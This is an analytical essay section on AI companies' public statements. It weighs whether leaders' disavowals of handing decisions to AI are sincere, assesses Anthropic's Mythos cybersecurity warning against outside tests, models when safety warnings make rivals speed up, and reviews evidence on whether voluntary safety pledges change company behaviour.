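Both sides had audiences to please. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of giving decisions to AI was adding to a public backlash. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and they dipped below their first-day price on the day Amodei replied. If he had changed his position for his new shareholders, his older statements should differ from the reply. Mowshowitz (2026) compared them in *Being Against Handoverism* and found Amodei's public view consistent.

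However, The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. In February he had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. That remark can be read as about particular tasks rather than governance, so it may not contradict his reply. That distinction is harder to maintain for a possibility he raised in a 2024 essay, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people.

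Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that other Anthropic leaders have supported handover much more explicitly. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favors handover. If that is roughly right, the community has no agreed position for Amodei to repeat, and his disavowal put him at odds with a large part of it. The disavowal is easier to explain as his real opinion, or as reassurance for the public and shareholders, than as a sign of group membership aimed at safety researchers.

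Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know people don't want a handover to AI, have no better plan, and are "mumbling applause light terms". An applause light is LessWrong's name for a phrase that wins approval without conveying anything. One way to detect it is to ask whether anyone would say the opposite. "Humans should stay in control" does fairly well on this test, because some people who build AI favor the opposite, but it conveys little until the speaker specifies which decisions humans must keep.

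### Belief, membership or both

People who believe in the risks may choose to work where others discuss them. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, for example, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September because of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Teslo also thinks the belief in handover is "sincerely held". One AI developer told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. Predicting an outcome one dislikes seems an odd way to signal group membership, although some groups respect people for facing bleak conclusions.

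Suppose 80% of a company's staff expect AI to be extremely dangerous, compared with 40% of similar researchers elsewhere. If 80% of new employees already hold this view when they arrive, selection explains the gap. If 40% hold it when they arrive and 80% do after two years, they may be conforming to their colleagues. They may also be responding to evidence from unreleased models that outsiders haven't seen.

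Another objection is that anyone can accuse anyone else of tribal speech. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Ball said that AI ethics critics on the progressive left "hate tech" and can't accept that AI will be powerful, because they would have to believe that "Big Tech is actually about to do something meaningful". A critic could reply that Ball attacks handover because OpenAI competes with Anthropic. Either accusation might be true, but neither is evidence of how powerful AI will become or whether a handover is likely. Outsiders can sometimes look for evidence that would distinguish the two explanations.

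| What to compare | Suggests sincere belief | Suggests a group marker |
|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | The statement changes after new test results or incidents, even if the group's view hasn't changed. | It changes when the group's view does, without new evidence. |
| **Audiences** | Investors, staff and regulators hear the same claim. | Each audience hears what it likes. |
| **Careers** | People held the view before joining and keep it after leaving. | They adopt it on joining and drop it on leaving. |
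| **Disagreement** | The speaker sometimes says things the group dislikes. | The speaker never does. |

The last comparison is often the easiest to make, because it needs only one speech. In the Harvard lecture, Ball said "I despise the silent consensus", but conceded that it might turn out to be right. Ball said that if companies run entirely by AI began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window". Someone who wanted only to please opponents of handover would probably have left out the concession.

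## Public warnings about dangerous models

A company that warns the public about a dangerous model is also telling customers, investors and rivals that the model is powerful. That makes the warning hard to interpret, because a company with a less impressive model might also want people to think its model is dangerous.

### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and warned that the effects on economies and national security could be severe.

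The company therefore kept the model from the general public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

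The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly responded by warning major banks, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*. Two weeks after the announcement, Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* also reported the remark.

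Companies had withheld models before. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use the full version for spam and disinformation. Critics called this hype, and two recent graduates built their own version that August. OpenAI released the full model in November, after it saw no strong evidence of misuse. In 2023 Meta announced a speech generator called Voicebox but kept it private for similar reasons.

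Critics of such warnings tend to conflate three claims: that the warning is false, that it is true but self-serving, and that it does harm by spurring rivals. Each claim needs different evidence, because a self-serving warning can still be accurate, and sincerity doesn't prevent a warning from making a race worse.

### Could the model do what Anthropic said?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own hacking tests on the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step sequence that AISI thinks would take a person 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude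 Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

The most widely cited objection is Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort works for AISLE, which sells its own system for finding flaws. He isolated the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had described and showed it to small, cheap models. All eight he tried found the simpler flaw, and some worked out much of the harder one. Fort concluded that the surrounding system matters more than the model. But these models had a much easier task than Mythos Preview, which had to search for the flaws itself. Fort acknowledges that his test does not show they could find and exploit a flaw unaided. When he gave six of them a repaired version of the code, only one reliably recognized that it was safe.

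*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a LessWrong essay by a security tester, describes a fairer comparison. Semgrep, a security company, told other models which files to search but gave them no hints, and none correctly identified either flaw. The essay also cites ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Mythos Preview took full control in 16 to 18 of 41 cases, compared with one or two for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic supported the test's development, so the results call for some caution, but the security firm XBOW also found Mythos Preview substantially better than earlier models at spotting flaws in source code. GPT-5.5 did about as well at more general hacking and cost less.

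GPT-5.5 was already on sale, which weakens the case that Anthropic was withholding a uniquely dangerous model but also fits its prediction that others would soon catch up. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that both models had exceeded AISI's estimate of how fast hacking ability was growing, which AISI had raised in February.

Results on real software varied. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the model had found only one, and he called the excitement a marketing stunt. The LessWrong essay's reply is that curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in existence. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISLE found six more flaws in curl after Anthropic's model had finished with it. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 flaws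 in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic also publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 of them to the people who maintain the software, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, noted at the time. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

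| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| **Candidates found by Claude models** | 37,966 |
| **Reviewed by outside security firms** | 6,376 |
| **Confirmed as real by those firms** | 6,009 |
| **Reported to maintainers** | 5,087, of which 3,225 skipped the outside review |
| **Patched** | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed, which is good evidence that most of the flaws are real. However, Anthropic hired the firms, and the rate may not hold for the candidates they haven't reviewed.

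Only about 12% of the reported flaws had patches. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who advises AISLE, had complained about this in June in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Anthropic says the rate is low because maintainers, many of them volunteers, can't keep up, and that some have asked it to slow down. A real flaw can go unpatched for months, so the low rate is weak evidence against the warning, but better evidence that much of the promised benefit had not yet arrived.

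The severity ratings are a more serious problem. About five months after the announcement, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that highly. Anthropic had reported in May that reviewers agreed with only 62% of Claude's high and critical ratings. Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while its detailed list contained only 202.

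Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details Schneier wanted, since they would help attackers. Instead, it publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the details. Once the details come out, anyone can check them against the hash, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real.

Overall, the evidence supports the warning's main claim, that Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. But it was probably not much better than GPT-5.5 at hacking in general, and Claude rated too many of the flaws as serious.

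### Was the warning an advertisement?

A true warning about AI can still be good for business. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that talk of extinction can promote the technology as extraordinarily powerful. In July, Anthropic released a commercial about asking "hard questions". Landymore (2026) observed in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* that the commercial implied AI could kill everyone.

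Parts of the Mythos announcement served Anthropic's interests too. Usage credits introduce customers to a product, and Anthropic planned to charge participants for the model once the credits ran out. Anthropic also told governments in the announcement that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", a policy that would favor Anthropic over Chinese competitors.

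Anthropic gave up general sales of its strongest model for about two months while it built safeguards. On 9 June it released two models of the same class, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, according to the website mythos.one. Giving up those sales is a modest sign of sincerity, and a weaker one if Anthropic wasn't ready to sell the model widely in April anyway.

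Altman's accusation is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives because he runs its main competitor. He has also made dramatic statements himself. According to Platformer, he said on another podcast that the effort to build superhuman AI was like the Manhattan Project. OpenAI later issued a similar warning about the hacking ability of its Astra model, so if such warnings are advertising, OpenAI's is too.

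A company's commercial motive for issuing a warning matters most when readers have no other evidence, and makes little difference to whether they should believe it once there is a good outside test. Suppose 90% of companies with a dangerous model would issue a warning, and so would 60% of companies with an ordinary model, because of the publicity. A reader who starts at even odds should then be only 60% confident that the danger is real. If an outside tester who confirms 90% of real dangers and 10% of false alarms then confirms this one, the reader's confidence should rise to 93%. If only 10% of companies with ordinary models would have issued the warning, the reader's confidence after the same confirmation should be 99%.

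### When a true warning makes a rival speed up

Some announcements are meant to persuade rivals to hold back, but a warning can lead them to speed up instead. Ding (2026) analyzes this effect in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, using a model in which every warning is true.

A company that tests its AI system and finds proof of a dangerous ability can publish a warning that others can verify, or stay silent. If it warns, defenders respond, for example by patching software. A rival also sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. The rival learns that the danger is real, which makes rushing riskier. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so the rival also infers that the company may be ahead, which makes catching up more valuable.

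| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | The chance that a company with a dangerous finding is advanced, meaning that it has a lead the rival could still close | 0.6 |
| **u** | How likely the rival must think it is that the company is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile | 0.4 |
| **b** | What the company gains by warning, from the defenders' response and any outside reward | 1.4 |
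| **K_H, K_L** | What an advanced company (H) and a less advanced one (L) lose if the rival speeds up | 2 and 1 |
| **k, C** | The cost of preparing the warning (k), which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to C | C = 4 |
| **x** | The chance that the rival speeds up after a warning | 0.5 |
| **z_H, z_L** | The shares of advanced and less advanced companies that warn, among those with a dangerous finding | 0.1 and 0.225 |
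| **m** | The rival's belief, after a warning, that the company is advanced | 0.4 |

The last three rows follow from the others. A company warns if its gain covers both the cost of preparing the warning and the expected loss from the rival's response. Since k is spread evenly between 0 and C, the shares that warn are

z_H = (b − K_H x)/C and z_L = (b − K_L x)/C

Advanced companies have more to lose from a faster rival, so they stay silent more often. A rational rival allows for this when it sees a warning:

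m = q z_H / (q z_H + (1 − q) z_L)

If the rival never responded, 35% of both kinds of company would warn. A warning would leave the rival's belief at 60%, above the 40% it needs, so it would want to speed up. If it always sped up, an advanced company would lose 2 by warning and gain at most 1.4. No advanced company would warn, and the rival would have nobody worth chasing. The equilibrium lies in between, where m equals u and the rival is indifferent. Solving for x gives

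x = b/b†, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u) = 2.8

Here b† is the gain from warning at which the rival would begin to speed up after every warning. With b at 1.4, it speeds up after half of them. Of the companies with a dangerous finding, 60% are advanced. Advanced companies warn 10% of the time and others 22.5%, so only 40% of the companies that warn are advanced. A voluntary warning is therefore weaker evidence of a lead than the finding itself would be.

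### Rewards, secrecy and the risk of an accident

Governments might want to reward companies for warning people. If a subsidy raises b from 1.4 to 1.75, advanced companies warn 12.5% of the time and others 28%. The rival's belief after each warning is still 40%, but it now speeds up after 62.5% of warnings. Overall, it speeds up 56% more often. An observer who studied only the published warnings would see more of them, from the same mix of companies, and could miss that the rival had become more likely to speed up after each one.

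Whether warnings make an accident less likely depends on how well defenders respond. Let σ be the amount by which their response lowers the chance of an accident, and d₁ the amount by which a faster rival raises it. A warning reduces risk on average if

d₁x < σ

In a numerical example, Ding sets σ at 3 percentage points and d₁ at 4. If the rival speeds up half the time, a warning lowers the risk by 3 points but adds back an average of 2, for a net reduction of 1. If the rival speeds up more than three-quarters of the time, warnings do more harm than good.

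Ding shows that voluntary warnings always reduce the expected risk if the company's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would hurt it too. Such a company would prepare a warning, and accept a faster rival, only if the defenders' response reduced the risk by more than the faster rival raised it. This is no longer guaranteed if the company also gets an outside reward for warning, and Ding counts publicity as such a reward. The accusation that a warning is marketing therefore matters even if the warning is true, because a company that benefits from the attention might publish a warning that makes everyone less safe.

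A small reward can still help if the company would bear little of the loss from an accident and so warns too rarely. In Ding's example, which uses somewhat different numbers, unrewarded warnings lower the overall chance of an accident by 0.020 percentage points. A reward of the best size nearly doubles that reduction, to 0.039 points, but a much larger one turns it into an increase of 0.077 points.

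Confidential reports to defenders may work better than bigger rewards. In the first example, suppose a confidential report is worth 1.2 to the company, slightly less than a public warning because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced company then gains only 0.2 more by going public and loses 2 if the rival speeds up, so it will go public only if the chance of that is at most 0.2/2, or 10%. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after exactly 10% of public warnings, down from 50%. Advanced companies now report 30% of their dangerous findings, about half of them in confidence. Less advanced companies report 32.5%, all in public. In Ding's own example, adding a confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

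These results depend on strong assumptions. A warning must be impossible to fake and must reveal nothing about the company's progress except by inference. Confidential reports must stay confidential. Rivals must be able to catch up, since news of an unbeatable lead would discourage them instead, and they must prefer their planned pace when they hear no news. The rival's belief stays at exactly 40% only because there is one rival with one threshold. If rivals differ in how much they lose by speeding up, a subsidy raises the belief a little. The guarantee about unrewarded warnings also fails if a faster rival mainly endangers people whose losses the company ignores.

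The Mythos announcement fits this account only in part. Anthropic published test scores alongside its warning, so rivals didn't have to infer how capable the model was. A week later OpenAI expanded a program that gives vetted security professionals access to its models, but the program had begun in February, and helping defenders is not the same as speeding up research. Ding accepts that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The evidence that rivals respond to news of progress in general is clearer. OpenAI has reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere. Those rumors included no warning of danger that might have discouraged it.

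Anthropic announced the danger publicly and sent the details of unpatched flaws to maintainers privately. If it had told only its partners and the government, at least one major rival would still have known, because Google was a partner, and organizations outside the group would have had less reason to prepare.

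## Whether voluntary pledges change what companies do

Companies that warn about a dangerous model usually also promise to handle it carefully. AI companies made most of these promises after mid-2023, so outsiders have had little time to see whether they change anything. Other industries have longer records. American chemical makers adopted a voluntary code in 1989, and more than a thousand companies set targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Researchers have compared both kinds of pledge with the companies' later emissions.

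### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association later responded with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but set no targets for emissions, so each company decided how much to reduce and could in theory comply by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress once a year, and in the code's first decade the association expelled none of them for failing to follow it.

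*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tests whether members reduced their toxic emissions faster than other chemical companies. King and Lenox used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 plants that belonged to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

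Dirtier companies were more likely to join. After joining, they reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past. But that comparison used little data, because only companies that joined or left after 1990 could affect the result. The study is therefore better evidence that membership didn't help than that it did harm.

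Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990, nonmembers began to improve faster, while members continued at roughly their old pace. Someone who looked only at members might have credited Responsible Care for their improvement.

Some companies may have joined Responsible Care to avoid criticism, since outsiders couldn't tell which members followed its code. King and Lenox also suggest that the program may have turned critics' attention to nonmembers. If so, it did reduce pollution, but mostly among companies that hadn't joined.

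The study covers only toxic releases, and its statistical models explain very little of the variation between companies. Members may also have looked dirtier at first because they reported their emissions more carefully. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later followed plants up to 2001 and found that membership increased emissions but reduced accidents. That makes some sense, since a company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, while its neighbors bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

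The industry replied that the program had changed. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it had replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification. King came to think that self-regulation can work if regulators or campaigners can discipline members and somebody impartial checks what they do, as King explains in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*

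### Vague climate promises and vanishing targets

Companies' climate reports consist largely of statements about the future, so they resemble AI safety frameworks more closely than the chemical code does. *How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 14,584 annual reports that large companies published between 2010 and 2020. The paper used a language model, ClimateBERT, to separate precise climate commitments, such as "we will cut emissions from our plants by 30% by 2030", from imprecise ones, such as "we will reduce our footprint".

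Bingler and colleagues call a high proportion of imprecise commitments cheap talk. Economists use the term differently, since a company may also face no consequences for making or breaking a precise promise. Still, companies with a higher proportion of imprecise commitments tended to have faster-growing emissions and more bad press. Companies that investors had singled out for pressure made fewer imprecise commitments, whereas voluntary disclosure standards did little to discourage them. These are correlations, and the investors didn't choose their targets at random, so the pressure may not have caused the difference.

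Companies can also be precise about the wrong things. *Cheap talk and cherry-picking* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) found that companies that had endorsed a well-known standard for reporting climate risks mostly disclosed the less important information and left out much of what investors needed. AI companies can do the same by reporting many routine tests in detail and saying little about the few that are relevant to catastrophic risks.

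A numerical target with a deadline should be harder to evade. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used a database of self-reported progress to check the outcomes of 1,041 companies' emissions targets for 2020. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought.

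| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Achieved the target** | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| **Failed** | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| **Stopped reporting on it** | 320 | 0 | 0 |

Of the companies that reported an outcome, 88% had succeeded. But among those that went silent about a target for total emissions, 63% would have missed it. If that rate held for all 320 silent companies, the overall success rate would be about 72%.

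Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair, which had a target for 2020. When that year came, its financial statements left out the target but included new ones for 2025 and 2045. Setting new targets isn't always an evasion, since a company may still be working to cut emissions. Jiang and colleagues found that some of the companies that stopped mentioning their targets had switched to more ambitious goals, and that the silent companies as a group cut emissions about as much as those that hit their targets.

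Companies gained more by announcing targets than they lost by missing them. After the announcements, they received more favorable media coverage and better environmental ratings. When companies missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found no significant change in share prices, coverage, ratings or shareholder proposals. They could find sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of those admitted the failure. All three failures that reached the news were among those 26. Shares in two of those three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell by 4% to 6% relative to expectations in the days around the articles. Though there are only two such cases, they suggest that a company may avoid public punishment for missing a target by hiding the failure.

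The study covers companies that chose to set targets, relies on what they reported, and ends in the first year of the pandemic, which changed many companies' emissions. But most of the silent companies had dropped their targets before 2020, so the pandemic can't explain their silence. Companies still make promises despite such results. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025.

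### Scoring the White House pledges

In 2023 fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest.

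The companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic had 80% and Google 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and eleven of them scored zero. (Elsewhere in the paper the average is 23%, because Palantir gets full marks there instead of a zero.)

A company could keep a promise, such as protecting its weights, and still score zero, because Wang and colleagues counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and security teams have good reason not to describe their defenses. Nobody knows what proportion of their measures companies published evidence of, but if it was half, a score of 17% would correspond to a true figure of about 34%.

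Other scores are probably too high. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, but many got full marks because they didn't make models that generate them. The eight that did averaged 84%. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any reasonable step towards a vague promise, even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

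The companies did best where a promise suited their business. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them. Only Google and Inflection had published evidence of giving their trust and safety teams real authority, and no company had shown that it helped citizens understand the technology. Some of this may reflect how Wang and colleagues interpreted loosely worded promises, but it is also what one would expect if companies mainly kept the promises that required little of them.

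### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies against an absolute standard instead of their own promises. For the summer edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. The evidence covered 37 indicators, including tests for dangerous abilities, protection for whistleblowers and military use.

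Anthropic got the index's highest grade, a C+. OpenAI, which had a C+ six months earlier, and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

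The graders know the field well, but they and the institute also have views about how companies should behave. One grader, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk, and another, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. The institute launched its own multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in early 2026, and in its summary of the index it describes the aim as creating "reputational pressure" on companies. A panel like this may be stricter than a panel of investors or engineers.

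The choice of indicators could also affect the ranking. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement against building superintelligence, which the institute organized. The report criticizes Mistral partly because its leaders downplay the risks of frontier AI. These indicators show whether a company agrees with the safety community, not how carefully it builds models. A company with excellent safeguards and a dismissive chief executive would score lower than it deserved.

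The graders don't seem easily swayed by what companies say, though. They gave poor marks even to companies that talk about safety the way they do, and the report concludes that reassuring statements from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how those companies act. The institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts, so readers can check the facts behind a grade, but not how each expert weighed them, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and lets each expert choose the weights.

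Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take the top three places in both the index and the White House study, with Meta close behind. This agreement between different methods is some reason to trust the rough order. But companies score better on both for publishing documents, so both could overrate a company that writes well about safety and underrate one that does safety work without publishing much about it.

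### Keeping track of the Seoul deadline

It is easier to track whether companies have published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul in 2024. METR counted twelve published frameworks among twenty signatories. Such a count requires little judgment, which leaves little room for bias, but a thin document counts the same as a thorough one, and the total doesn't show whether companies follow their frameworks.

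Trackers can still catch a missed deadline that might otherwise go unnoticed. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months. When xAI missed that deadline, a watchdog group called The Midas Project pointed it out and the press reported it. xAI published a new version that August. It may have intended to finish the document anyway, but it didn't drop the promise silently, the way 320 companies dropped their climate targets. Because there are only twenty signatories, a small group of volunteers can notice most such lapses.

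### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It announced that it would dedicate "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to this problem "over the next four years". The promise was unusually specific. It was also large, since computing power is among the most valuable things an AI company has.

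The pledge was also ambiguous. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023. It could have meant to reserve 20,000 of them for all four years, or to give the team the equivalent of 20,000 chips for one year, spread over four, averaging 5,000 at a time. On either reading, because the pledge covered only chips secured "to date", it would amount to a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more. If the total doubled every year, 20,000 chips would be only 1.25% of it by July 2027.

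The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%.

OpenAI continued to do alignment research in other teams, and the four years aren't over, so it could argue that the promise still stands. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI is keeping it unless the company publishes how much compute that research has used. But the team that was promised the compute was short of chips in the first year, which would be unlikely if OpenAI had meant to keep its promise.

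A broken pledge shows that the company promised more than it wanted to give, but the pledge may still have changed what the company did. If OpenAI gave the team 5% of its chips and would have given it 2% without the promise, the pledge more than doubled the team's share, even though a scorecard would record only that OpenAI broke it.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic kept its promise to strengthen its safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had narrowed the security standard shortly before. The safeguards included the weapons filters and limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, so that stealing the weights would take longer. Both required resources. A research version of the filters, which Anthropic described early that year, increased the computing needed to run a model by about 24%.

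Karnofsky's account of dozens of busy staff working to get the filters into live products is the best evidence that the policy made a difference. But a company has other reasons to block help with weapons, including the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity, and its employees' consciences. Without the policy, Anthropic might still have built filters, but weaker ones or at a later date. In that case, the policy deserves credit only for making them stronger or getting them built sooner.

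Other companies' behavior doesn't settle the question. Eight weeks later, OpenAI decided to treat its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and turned on similar protections. OpenAI's own framework called for these protections, so its decision doesn't show that a leading company without a pledge would have done the same by mid-2025. DeepSeek had published no framework and had reported no biological or chemical tests of its R1 model, but it also differed from Anthropic in its country, its resources and its practice of letting anyone download its models.

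The filters were off on contractors' platforms for eleven months, which shows that a policy can change a company's main products without reaching all of its systems. Someone who checked Claude's public version during that time would have found the promised filters working. To test whether a company keeps such a pledge, an outsider would need a list of everywhere people can use the model, which usually only the company has.

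### OpenAI and a model rated Critical

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. Astra could find an unknown flaw in a well-maintained browser and turn it into a working attack without a person directing each step. *Path to Astra, OpenAI의 Critical 사이버보안 임계선을 넘은 첫 모델 Astra* (2026), a Korean analysis of OpenAI's announcement, points out that a Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release. The April 2025 version of the framework is stricter than this description, because it requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

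OpenAI announced the rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later. According to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026), OpenAI limited the released version to defensive work and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, a program for defenders. These limits match the framework's purpose, and OpenAI gave up some sales by imposing them.

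The release alone doesn't show whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt. OpenAI would have complied if it had stopped work on Astra as soon as the model met the threshold and resumed only after specifying the safeguards, or if the safeguards were ready beforehand. A one-line summary accompanying *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) mentions a pause about a month before the release, because the model had triggered safety protocols. The summary is too brief to establish that OpenAI stopped a training run, and it could equally refer to a pause in testing or in the release. If OpenAI confirmed the dates and the rule that required the pause, the pause would be among the best evidence that a safety framework had interrupted a company's work.

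OpenAI also had reasons to be careful that were unrelated to its framework. In June, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, and the Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. After that, any company with a model as good at hacking as Astra might have limited its release to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview had also given OpenAI an example to follow.

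OpenAI kept building models of this kind after the rating. On 5 November it introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it had trained specifically to find exploitable flaws and develop fixes while staying within the limits researchers set. The framework allows this if the safeguards are good enough. The Critical rating seems to have constrained how OpenAI released such models, but there is little sign so far that it slowed their development.

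### What the company would have done anyway

All of these studies and cases run into the same difficulty. A pledge's effect is a difference between two quantities, and outsiders can observe only the first:

effect of the pledge = what the company did − what it would have done without the pledge

If a company has already hired testers when it promises to test its next model, it will keep the promise without changing what it does. Companies have good reason to choose such promises, because they bring praise for almost no extra work. So a high rate of kept promises may mean that companies are disciplined, or that they promised little beyond what they already planned to do.

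Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't can make the pledge look more or less effective than it is. Suppose that, without a pledge, careful companies adopt a safeguard 90% of the time and careless ones 20% of the time. If only the careful companies sign, signatories will have a 90% adoption rate and the rest 20%, even if the pledge has no effect. If only the careless companies sign, to deflect criticism, and the pledge raises their rate to 40%, it will look harmful because the companies that didn't sign will still have a 90% rate.

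Wang and colleagues found that the companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that joined that September averaged 45%. They suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The first group included most of the largest developers, which have more staff and more reason to write safety documents. The 24-point gap is therefore weak evidence of how signing affected either group.

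### Comparisons that could isolate a pledge's effect

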